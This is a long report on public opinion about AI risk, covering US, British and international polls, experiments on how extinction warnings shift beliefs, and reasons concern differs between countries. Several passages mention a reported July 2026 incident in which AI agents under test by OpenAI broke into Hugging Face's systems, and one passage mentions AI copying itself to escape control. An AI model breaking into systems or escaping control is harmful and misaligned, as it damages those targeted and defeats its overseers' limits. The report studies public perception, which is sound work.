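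In a YouGov (2026) poll of 1,099 adult citizens, conducted between 31 March and 2 April 2026, 46% expected AI to have negative effects on society. That was almost the same as in June 2025, so the earlier rise on this question was probably real. Distrust of AI's accuracy rose from 43% to 50% between March and June 2025, but was down to 45% in spring 2026.

Fear about jobs fell during the first of these periods, so it doesn't explain the rise in concern. The share of American workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, then rose to 41% in spring 2026.

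### The break-in and the warnings of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off a national debate about extinction, and AI executives publicly called for slower development and more oversight. Pew finished its 2026 American and international interviews by the end of June, so the results cannot reflect these events.

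A Reuters/Ipsos series does cover them, but it began only in March 2026, long after ChatGPT's release. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that 39% of Americans said in September that AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure so far. The poll of 1,277 adults ended on 20 September and had a margin of error of three points. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin on the change is about 4.2 points, so the three-point rise could easily be chance.

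In the same poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and stronger safety standards. If these warnings had a large effect on how people judged AI's current impact, the rise should have been larger. But half of respondents gave neither a positive nor a negative answer, so many may still have been making up their minds.

Quinnipiac's repeated question gives a similar result. In the poll released on 30 March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). In the 30 September release, after both the break-in and the warnings, 53% did. The share expecting more good than harm was 34% both times. So the two events together probably didn't make Americans much gloomier about AI in everyday life, or their effect on some people offset an improvement among others.

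However, this question may not detect the effect well. A warning that AI could one day escape human control gives people no reason to expect more trouble from AI in their daily lives now. Someone could read about the break-in, become frightened about human survival and still give Quinnipiac the same answer as in March.

Questions about extinction should be more sensitive, and the answers to YouGov's did change. YouGov reported in September that 61% of liberals were concerned about AI ending the human race, up from 42% in 2023. The share of conservatives was 44%, compared with 45% in 2023. Even if each poll had only 300 liberals, the margin of error on the change would be about 11 points after weighting, so the 19-point rise among liberals is convincing.

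The timing of that rise is much less clear, because the comparison spans three years. Some of it may date from the first half of 2025, when the national figure rose by six points. The divide also makes a purely event-driven explanation less likely, because warnings that frightened everyone who heard them should have made conservatives more concerned too. Liberals may have come to see AI as the project of an administration and a group of executives they distrust, which would make them more receptive to warnings.

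Other September results support a recent increase, though less precisely. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* reports a quick rise in concern, citing a poll for The Economist taken between 18 and 21 September. The Politico poll that The Express Tribune reported was a one-off, so it cannot show whether more people were worried in mid-September than in August.

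If 2026 follows the pattern of 2023, some of the September alarm will fade. Fear of extinction dropped by ten points in the 20 months after YouGov first measured it, even though the experts who had warned of it did not withdraw their warnings. But in 2023 AI was new to most people and no AI system had broken into another company's computers, so that year may be a poor guide.

### Britain

Britain has the longest series of polls on AI and extinction, which YouGov began six years before ChatGPT. YouGov asked people to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) found that it had risen to 17% shortly after the CAIS statement. With about 1,000 people in each poll, the margin of error on that 10-point rise would be less than four points, even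 after weighting.

AI was the only cause on the list to gain ground in those 15 months, while the share of the public expecting an extinction event in their lifetime held at about one in ten. Britons seem to have come to see AI as a more likely cause of extinction without expecting extinction any sooner. In a different YouGov question from the same period, 17% thought first of AI's apocalyptic potential when they considered the technology, compared with 52% who thought first of everyday effects such as those on jobs.

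Support for preparation rose much further. The share of Britons who wanted the government to have realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023. The 2023 figure put AI level with meteorites and earthquakes, but well below nuclear threats at 88% and pandemics at 87%. Some of the rise came before ChatGPT, so the chatbot and the warnings cannot account for all of it.

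Fear of extinction through AI does not seem to have kept growing in Britain after 2023. When YouGov put a similar list to people in nine Western countries in August 2025, the figure was no higher than 16% in any of them. The British figure was therefore at least a point lower than two years earlier, and may have been as low as 9%. The American fall in 2023 and 2024 was similar, which suggests that the warnings of spring 2023 had only a temporary effect in both countries.

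By September 2026, worry in Britain was rising again. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in the week of the warnings, but an increase since an earlier poll could have happened before that week. The poll covers AI's overall impact, so it is weak evidence about fear of extinction. Ipsos (2026) also reported record anxiety in Britain about technology, in a preview of its annual Global Trends survey. Ipsos probably did most of those interviews before the warnings, since a survey in many countries takes time to run and process. If so, British unease had been building for other reasons as well.

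### Did countries move together?

People in many countries became more nervous about AI at about the same time as Americans did. In Ipsos' AI Monitor, as presented by Stanford HAI, the share of people across all surveyed countries who said AI products made them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then was 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Pew's American series shows a similar pattern, with one large jump in the first year of ChatGPT and little change afterwards.

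Ipsos changed its list of countries between editions, but this is unlikely to explain a 13-point jump. Replacing three of 30 equally weighted countries with ones where people are 30 points more nervous would raise the overall figure by only three points. The two-point rise from 2024 to 2025, however, could come partly from such changes.

The simultaneous jump suggests a cause that reached many countries at once. ChatGPT is a better fit than the open letter or Hinton's departure, which were covered mostly in the English-speaking press. But the CAIS statement also made headlines in many countries, and Ipsos surveys only once a year, so the timing does not show whether ChatGPT or the warnings caused the jump.

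After 2023, concern diverged across countries. Nervousness rose by 14 points in India between 2024 and 2025, the largest increase of any country in the survey, while excitement there rose by two. The average country had about 770 respondents in 2025, which would put the margin of error on a change at about 6.5 points after weighting, so India's rise is very probably real. DeepSeek was released between the two surveys, but it was news everywhere, so it cannot by itself explain why nervousness rose so much more in India than in other countries.

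In several countries, people became more positive even as nervousness stayed high. Between 2022 and 2025, the share saying that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Britain. In the United States, the share telling Pew they were mainly excited about AI fell from 15% to 10% over nearly the same period. The questions differ, so the comparison is loose, but Germans and Americans seem to have reacted differently to the same few years of AI news.

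Pew's two international surveys, a year apart, add only a little evidence about how concern has changed. The second survey added 12 countries, which makes the two medians hard to compare, so each country has to be compared with its own earlier result. With roughly 1,200 interviews each time, a country's result would need to change by about five points to be distinguishable from sampling error. If Pew tested all 25 original countries, chance would produce about one apparent change even if opinion had not changed anywhere. A rise in only one country therefore deserves some suspicion.

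Young Americans no longer fit the international age pattern. In 2025, Poushter and colleagues found that older adults were more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned about AI in 18 of 25 countries. By June 2026, Americans under 30 were eight percentage points more likely to be mainly concerned than those aged 50 to 64.

### Why timing cannot prove cause

When worry rises around the time of an event, the event may have caused the rise, or something else may have happened between the same two polls. In September 2026, for example, Americans heard within a few weeks about a resignation, executives' warnings, a summer break-in and new government proposals, including the Call for Control. A slow change can also look like a reaction to whatever happened just before the latest poll. The steady rise among young Americans would have looked like one if Pew had asked only in 2024 and 2026.

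The timing of polls also makes changes in concern harder to track. Editors commission polls on extinction when the subject is in the news, so many figures come from alarming months and few from quiet ones. The Politico, Reuters/Ipsos, Economist/YouGov and Quinnipiac polls all appeared within about two weeks in September 2026. A fall in concern over the following winter could go unnoticed if nobody paid for a poll.

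Researchers can improve on a before-and-after comparison by adding a comparison group. Suppose newspapers in one country report a warning for a week and those in a neighbouring country ignore it. Worry rises from 40% to 48% in the first country and from 38% to 43% in the second. The best estimate of the warning's effect is the three-point difference between these increases, assuming worry would otherwise have risen equally in both countries. Detecting an effect this small requires large samples. With four polls of 1,000 people each, the margin of error on the estimate is more than six points, even before weighting.

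When an event happens during a survey, researchers can test its effect more cleanly by comparing people who answered in the days before it with people who answered the same questions in the days after. The main danger is that late respondents may differ from early ones, for example because they are busier. Experiments that show a warning to randomly chosen people avoid this problem, but they measure the effect of a single reading rather than weeks of news.

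Surveying the same people repeatedly also helps, because it removes most of the error that comes from drawing a new sample. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026 and reached 93% of them again in June and July. If answers in the two rounds had a correlation of 0.6, the margin of error on a change would fall from about five percentage points to about three. The second round ended on 19 July, so a third could show how many people changed their answers after the September warnings, and whether those who had followed the news changed more than others.

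## Can a book, a film or an expert warning change people's minds?

People usually say they see somewhat more danger after reading, watching or hearing a warning about AI catastrophe. Researchers know much less about whether the change lasts or leads anyone to act. The best evidence comes from experiments, because national polls cannot isolate the effect of a single warning.

### Three ways a warning can work

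The most obvious route is persuasion, in which people are convinced by an argument or fact that is new to them. Someone who assumed that engineers could always switch off a dangerous AI system might become more worried after learning that a system could copy itself to other computers.

When the news covers an issue heavily, people think of it more often and rank it higher among the country's problems, even if their view of the facts stays the same. This effect on an issue's salience is called agenda setting. For example, someone who has long thought AI dangerous might mention it to a pollster only in a week when it leads the news. Persuasion, by contrast, changes how likely or how bad people think a catastrophe would be.

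Warnings from prominent people work through trust in the speaker. Few people have time to study whether an AI system could escape human control, so many judge the risk by who is worried about it. A warning from Geoffrey Hinton may carry weight because he helped invent the technology. The same warning from a technology executive may sound like advertising to someone who dislikes the company.

People reject warnings for different reasons, which call for different approaches. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted the reasons Americans gave and found that 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction and 8.8% expected people to keep AI under control, while many others thought different threats were more imminent. A good argument might persuade someone who believes AI will stay under control, but it would do less for someone who accepts the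 danger and worries more about nuclear war.

### Experiments with news stories

The largest test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines and short introductions about human extinction from AI, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the stories would differ in content but not in tone.

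People who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A shift of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point while the rest stayed where they were. On a ten-point scale, the third experiment showed a rise of 0.31, which is proportionally smaller and could be due to chance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

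That allowance matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects existed, 69 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives on average.

The experiments were mainly designed to test a common criticism of extinction warnings, that they distract people from the harm AI already does. There was no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, readers of extinction stories rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after the adjustment. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could also be due to chance. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

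The critics could still be right about institutions. A reader can worry about deepfakes and extinction at once, but a newspaper has limited space on its front page and a parliamentary committee has limited time for inquiries. An experiment with headlines cannot show whether extinction crowds out other AI risks in these institutions.

In an earlier study, *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, Georgiadis asked 500 people, before and after they read an article or watched a video, how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and the rise was 4.8 percentage points larger for videos than for articles.

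This study had no control group, so some of the increase may come from participants guessing what the researcher hoped to hear. An average of 40% of participants moved AI up their list of extinction threats or named it for the first time, but random changes between the first and second attempts could inflate that figure. A control group would have shown how many people make such changes without seeing a warning.

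*AI X-risk in the News* applied the same before-and-after measure to individual news items. The largest rise, 11 points, followed an article in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Items from CNN and CNBC produced rises of 9 points, and another Time article, by Barten and Yampolskiy, produced a rise of about 4. The study concluded that reputable outlets had more influence, but Time's reputation cannot explain the gap between its two articles.

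That seven-point gap may be due to chance. If each item had 50 readers, as in Georgiadis's study, and the changes in their estimates had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the difference between two items would be about eight points, which is larger than the gap.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development. He talked for 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and then took questions.

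*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports audience members' estimates, before and after the event, of the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which makes the change look bigger than it was, since 54 of the 89 did not change their answer.

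People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the group's average rose by 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rose by three points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers' larger increase was not simply a result of having more room to rise.

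The audience was far from typical, since 93% already agreed with the CAIS statement before the talk, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The event had no comparison group, the speaker co-authored the study, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even anonymously. The six-point rise is therefore good evidence that the event shifted some interested people's views for at least an hour or so, but weak evidence about people who would never attend such a talk.

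Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, also found that a single reading did not significantly change experts' views. He surveyed 111 AI specialists and randomly gave each of them one of four readings, including an essay by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a magazine article that did not mention extinction. But only 87 people reached the final questions, about 22 per reading, so the survey could have detected only a large effect.

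Asking people whether their views have changed probably produces higher figures than comparing their answers before and after. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of participants said that about three minutes of material had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks. At Harvard, where researchers compared answers, 33% gave a higher estimate after more than an hour of material. The audiences also differed, which may explain some of the gap.

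### Who gives the warning

The best recent evidence on how people react to warnings from prominent figures comes from American focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August 2026 in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

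In August, instead of the executives' statements, the company used an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a sizable persuasive effect and concluded that a real incident had made catastrophe plausible to people who had dismissed the idea as fearmongering.

The comparison is not clean because the company also dropped a weak argument from the script, that AI makes people dumber, and acknowledged that the risks sounded like Hollywood. Participants then brought up films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Engagious also did not publish the number of participants, so its result is a promising idea to test in a proper experiment.

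The conservatives may have distrusted these three executives rather than experts in general. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had endorsements from a more varied group, including a retired three-star general, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. MIRI (2025) believes that people take the problem more seriously when they hear about it from sources they already trust. This is plausible, but it is based on the impressions of MIRI's own staff.

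### Which warnings would make people act?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction warnings have won headlines without creating a public movement. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans from online panels. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

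The study used a method called maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw a different set of four messages and chose the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message about 3.3 times. A simple way to score a message is to subtract its "least compelling" choices from its "most compelling" choices, then divide by the number of times it appeared. A message that appeared 100 times, with 20 "most" choices and 35 "least" choices, would score −0.15.

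Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest, and ranked last or second to last in most groups. Among 18-to-24-year-olds, they ranked fourth of six.

The method measures only relative appeal, not how many people would sign a petition. One theme has to come last, even if every message would persuade thousands of people to sign. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme well. A single message about an AI therapist lowered the score of the whole mental health theme, so better-written extinction messages might have scored higher.

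The messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants. An AI-assisted weapon that killed millions would also be a catastrophe, so the test is stronger evidence against messages about extinction than against messages about catastrophic AI risk in general. Although the jobs messages succeeded, people in focus groups rarely saw their jobs as a political matter. They cared deeply about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain.

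Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the low score. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI. The first fits the results poorly, because the weapons messages were about mass death and the children's theme reminded focus groups of teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots. The third fits better, since most people know a child or have a job.

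The argument also draws on a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, where two of the researchers work. It questioned about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty per cent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, but AI ranked well below war, climate change and unemployment among the problems people considered important. Citing this survey and others, Trippenbach and colleagues also put concern about losing control of AI at around 60%. On that evidence, people say they are about as worried about loss of control as about jobs, although messages about extinction do less to make them want to act. The five-country survey did not compare messages, so it cannot show whether Poles or Germans would rank them as Americans did.

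Google searches provide some evidence on agenda setting. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the CAIS statement appeared, but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. The data end in September 2025, so they miss the much more prominent extinction debate a year later.

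### A bestseller and a documentary

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. According to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, it reached seventh on the New York Times nonfiction list for combined print and e-books and eighth on the hardcover nonfiction list. MIRI (2026) reports that The New Yorker and The Guardian named it among the best books of the year, and that Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian translations had appeared by March 2026. Some reviewers called it a must-read, while others dismissed it.

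A place on the bestseller list shows how a book sold compared with others that week. No total sales figure has turned up, though MIRI said the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. Supporters had also worked hard to get it onto the list, so many early buyers probably already agreed with it.

The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Its distributor, Focus Features, describes it as the story of co-director Daniel Roher, an expectant father trying to understand the world his child will inherit. Yudkowsky is among the interviewees. MIRI urged supporters to fill cinemas on the opening weekend and to hire whole theatres.

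*The AI Doc* had a small cinema audience. It took $646,020 from 786 cinemas on its opening weekend, or about $820 per cinema, and about $1.27 million in all, according to The Numbers' box-office record. If the average ticket cost $11.50, the film sold roughly 110,000 tickets, about one for every 2,400 American adults. Even if it had made every viewer newly concerned, the national share of concerned adults would have risen by 0.04 percentage points. These figures exclude people who later watched it at home.

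No poll appears to have surveyed readers or viewers before and after either work. National polls repeated over time are little help in measuring the works' effect. Pew's measure of general concern barely changed between June 2025, before either came out, and June 2026. YouGov's September 2026 figures on extinction also reflect the Hugging Face break-in and that month's warnings.

Researchers could measure the book's effect by sending it to randomly chosen people, sending a different book to others, and surveying both groups a few months later. The Harvard survey is the nearest substitute, but the people it surveyed had chosen to attend and heard a talk instead of reading the book.

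The book may have more influence through a few powerful readers than through its sales. Brad Sherman, a Democratic member of Congress, held up a copy at a hearing in January 2026 and cited it the next month when he announced legislation on keeping AI under control. He might have proposed the legislation without it. MIRI reports that several members of Congress said the book had affected their thinking, though MIRI has an interest in saying so.

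### Two older films about the end of the world

*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, drew about 100 million American viewers on 20 November 1983. Trippenbach and colleagues say it mobilised the public. They suggest that it worked where warnings about AI do not because many viewers remembered the destruction of the Second World War. But when William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University polled Americans shortly before and after the broadcast, they found little change in opinion on nuclear policy. Months of publicity may have shifted opinion before the first poll, and Americans already knew that nuclear war would be terrible.

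President Ronald Reagan saw the film before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. He had disliked nuclear weapons long before 1983, so it is hard to say how much the film contributed to the treaty.

*The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which climate change brings on a sudden ice age, had a measurable effect on its viewers. The American researcher Anthony Leiserowitz found that 83% of those who had seen it were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who had not. People who were already worried may have been more likely to see the film, which would exaggerate the effect. Only about one adult in ten saw it, so even if it caused the whole 11-point difference, it would have raised the national figure by only about one point. Leiserowitz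 found no general shift in public opinion.

In Britain, Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned cinemagoers before and after the same film. Afterward, viewers were more concerned about climate change and more motivated to act on it, but they thought it less likely to cause extreme events. The film's exaggerations may have made the real danger seem like fiction, and AI warnings that remind people of *Terminator* could have the same effect.

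### Do warnings about extinction work?

Campaigners disagree about whether to talk about extinction at all. Those in favour can cite experiments in which warnings raised concern, and those against can cite the message test and the low search figures, but these studies measured different things.

| Study | Participants | Result | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 Americans and Britons | Belief that AI can cause a catastrophe rose by 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale | Same session |
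| Georgiadis | 500 Americans and Dutch | Average estimate of extinction risk rose by 6.8 points | Same session |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a Harvard talk | Average estimate of risk rose by 6 points | Same evening |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Extinction came last of six themes as a reason to act | Same session |

The first three studies measured belief and the last measured what people said would make them act, so both sides could be right. A father might raise his estimate of the chance of extinction from 10% to 20% after watching a video, and still be more likely to sign a petition about chatbots and children than one about extinction.

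Large randomised experiments provide part of the evidence that warnings raise concern. The evidence that warnings fail to mobilise people is weaker, because it comes mainly from one ranking of 18 messages in one country. Nobody has shown that warnings do mobilise people, either. Hoes and Gilardi included petition questions in their research, but their article concentrates on how people rated the risks.

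All the participants lived in rich Western countries, mostly the United States. People's responses to warnings from prominent figures depend on whom they trust, so a warning from Altman might persuade South Koreans more or less than it persuades American conservatives. The results therefore cannot explain why some countries worry more than others.

None of the four studies questioned people again later. Georgiadis cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist, which would leave a rise of about three and a half points. The decline in Americans' fear of extinction after the warnings of spring 2023 also suggests that such effects fade, though a real campaign can repeat its message for years.

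Campaigners may be able to combine warnings about present harms with warnings about catastrophe. Engagious found that one script worked with both liberals and conservatives. It began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and only then raised catastrophe. Engagious did not test the same material in a different order, so the order may not be why the script worked.

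A better experiment would randomly show people a message about extinction, a message about children or no message, and then invite everyone to write to their representative. If 5% of people wrote without seeing a message and 7% wrote after seeing one, the researchers would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could ask everyone the same questions about AI a month later to see how much of the effect remained.

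## Why do some countries worry more than others?

Researchers and commentators have offered six main explanations: wealth, trust in government, hopes for the economy, personal use of AI, culture, and the language in which people follow the news. Each fits many countries but fails badly in at least one. Nearly all the evidence is about general concern about AI, and much less is known about why some countries fear catastrophe more than others.

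Pew's 2025 survey is the best source for testing several of the explanations because it measured awareness, trust and concern in the same 25 countries. The table shows 12 of those countries, using percentages from Poushter and colleagues.

| Country | Heard or read a lot about AI | Trust their own country to regulate AI | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 47% | 44% | 50% |
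| Australia | 44% | 65% | 49% |
| Brazil | 22% | 36% | 48% |
| Greece | 34% | 22% | 47% |
| Britain | 41% | 57% | 39% |
| France | 52% | 47% | 35% |
| Germany | 51% | 70% | 29% |
| Japan | 53% | 41% | 28% |
| Nigeria | 17% | 46% | 24% |
| Israel | 36% | 72% | 21% |
| India | 14% | 89% | 19% |
| South Korea | 21% | 55% | 16% |

### Income and awareness

Many commentators first point to national income. *Who trusts AI*, a polling overview from Economics Observatory, a British site where economists explain research, reports that in Ipsos data every country with a GDP per person below $36,000 (adjusted for local prices), roughly the level of Malaysia or Chile, expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks. The most cautious countries were all richer than that.

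The overview also describes a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, in which workers in more developed countries were less optimistic about AI's economic effects. The study suggested three reasons. People in poorer countries may see AI as a way to modernise industry and make up for missing skills, while people in richer countries see it as a replacement for skilled workers. Workers in rich countries also know more about information technology, including its dangers. And generative AI mostly automates office and service work, which is more common in rich countries. The last reason fits Public First's 15-country poll, in which, according to GZERO Media, worry about white-collar and entry-level jobs was especially acute in advanced economies.

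The second reason assumes that people in richer countries have heard more about AI, and that hearing more leads to worry. Pew's data support the first step much more strongly than the second. Poushter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between GDP per person and the share of people who had heard a lot about AI, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Pew's percentages for the 25 countries give a correlation of only about 0.36 between awareness and concern, which means that about 13% of the variation in concern goes with awareness. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in 13. Japan, France and Germany had the highest awareness, but none of them was more than a percentage point above the median for concern.

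Income also explains little of the difference between countries on this question. The median share of people who were mainly concerned was 36% in the 16 high-income countries and 31% in the nine middle-income ones. Some of that gap comes from people without an opinion. In India, 26% of respondents chose none of the three answers, and in Nigeria 20% did. Excluding these people in every country narrows the gap to less than four points.

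South Korea is rich, but its people were the least concerned of all. They had also heard surprisingly little about AI for such a wealthy country, which might explain their low concern, but a year later 76% of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Israel is rich and slightly more aware than the median country, yet only 21% of Israelis were mainly concerned. Brazil shows the opposite pattern, with low awareness and high concern.

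GlobeScan's survey of 33 markets also fits poorly with the idea that wealth explains worry. In the survey, 40% of Gen Z respondents in the United States called the dangers of AI "very serious", as did 39% in both Indonesia and South Africa. Wealth predicts which countries expect job losses much better than it predicts which are worried overall.

### Informed people and informed countries

Even where people in better-informed countries do worry more, information may not be the cause. Two hypothetical countries, R (rich) and M (middle-income), show why.

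| | Country R | Country M |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are well informed about AI | 50% | 15% |
| Worried, among the well informed | 45% | 20% |
| Worried, among everyone else | 55% | 30% |
| Worried, whole country | 50% | 28.5% |

Concern is 50 in R (0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 55) and 28.5 in M (0.15 × 20 + 0.85 × 30). Within each country, concern is 10 points lower among well-informed people than among others, yet it is far higher overall in R, where half the population is well informed, than in M, where 15% is.

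Suppose M's government concluded from the bottom row that information frightens people, and cancelled a public education campaign. That would have been a mistake, because if the campaign had raised the informed share to half, and the newly informed had come to think like the already informed, worry in M would have fallen to 25%. Something else about R, perhaps its politics or its newspapers, makes both groups 25 points more worried than their counterparts in M. Statisticians call the government's mistake the ecological fallacy (drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages).

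The real 2025 data show a milder version of this pattern. In many of Pew's countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Across the 25 countries, though, awareness has almost no correlation with excitement (about −0.12) and a weak positive correlation with concern.

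*Navigating Public Opinion on AI in Singapore* (2025), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, found serious public concern about AI's potential harm and concluded that the fear probably came from a lack of knowledge. A lack of knowledge may well explain the fear of individual Singaporeans, but it can't explain why Singapore as a whole is calmer than Britain.

In Pew's 2026 survey, people who had heard a lot about AI were more pessimistic about jobs than others in their country, and richer, better-informed countries were more pessimistic than poorer ones. Both patterns fit the idea that awareness raises fear about jobs, whereas the individual and country patterns for general concern do not match.

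### Trust in one's own government

People who expect the authorities to write sensible rules and enforce them can see a danger in AI and remain fairly calm. The countries at the two ends of the Ipsos survey fit this idea. According to Stanford HAI, 81% of people in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly in 2025, compared with an average of 54% and a low of 31% in the United States. The same report places North American and European countries mostly at the nervous end of the scale and Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic.

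Pew's data from 25 countries also show that concern about AI tends to be lower where more people trust their own country to regulate it (correlation of about −0.51). A link this strong would appear by chance less than one time in 100. The correlation is still −0.42 without India, which has an unusually large influence on the result. Trust statistically accounts for about 26% of the variation in concern, twice as much as awareness does. Together they account for about 35%, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

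The United States is much less of an outlier in Pew's survey, where 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and Greece, Argentina, Brazil, Italy and Japan all scored lower. Ipsos also surveyed the last four at about the same time, so the wording probably matters. Ipsos asked about the government, while Pew asked about the country. An American with no faith in the current administration might still trust the courts or state legislatures.

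Several countries don't fit the pattern of higher trust and lower concern. Japanese people had little trust in their country's ability to regulate AI, but only 28% were mainly concerned about it. Australians and Canadians had plenty of trust and were among the most concerned. Nearly nine in ten Indians trusted their country to regulate AI in early 2025, while nervousness about AI products was rising faster in India than in any other country Ipsos surveyed.

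Trust may lead people to accept a risk they still worry about. RSIS's *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025), a separate online survey, found that residents of Singapore supported the use of AI and trusted their government, universities and armed forces to oversee it. RSIS had also documented serious concerns among the same public.

The effect may also run the other way, with people who like AI assuming their government will handle it well. In 19 of the countries Pew surveyed, people who were mainly excited about AI had more trust than people who were mainly concerned. In Greece, 51% of the mainly excited trusted their country, compared with 16% of the mainly concerned. But people's views of AI can't fully explain their trust. Something about the country also matters, because 55% of mainly concerned Australians trusted their country, a higher share than among mainly excited Greeks.

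Which party is in power may explain some of the difference. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and people leaning Republican did, compared with 36% of Democrats and people leaning Democratic. If trust reduces worry, worry should have grown among Americans on the left after Donald Trump returned to office. YouGov's polls on extinction roughly fit this, as concern rose 19 points among liberals between 2023 and 2026 and stayed flat among conservatives. Much else changed in AI over those three years, so this evidence is only suggestive.

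### What people expect to gain

People may also worry less where they think AI will make their country richer. In Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025), the countries most excited about AI tended to be those that expected the greatest economic benefit from it. Stanford HAI reports that respondents in China, Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore were relatively hopeful about AI's effect on both their own jobs and the job market. Only 33% of Americans thought AI would make their job better, compared with 40% across all countries surveyed.

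The link between being excited about AI and expecting it to help the economy is strong and consistent, but the two are nearly the same opinion, so the link does little to explain where that opinion came from. A better test would use something measured separately, such as wage growth over the past decade.

The GlobeScan results suggest that such a test might not find a strong link between economic conditions and concern about AI. India has one of the fastest-growing large economies, and South Africa has some of the world's highest youth unemployment, yet young people in the two countries were almost equally likely to call AI's dangers very serious.

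### Personal use

Using AI might reassure people, because a tool that drafts emails and makes simple mistakes may not seem dangerous. Workplace surveys by the University of Melbourne and KPMG seem to support this. More than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they regularly used AI at work, and their trust in AI was similarly high. In most of North America and Europe, about half used it regularly and between 40% and 48% trusted it. The differences between countries remained after the researchers accounted for age and education.

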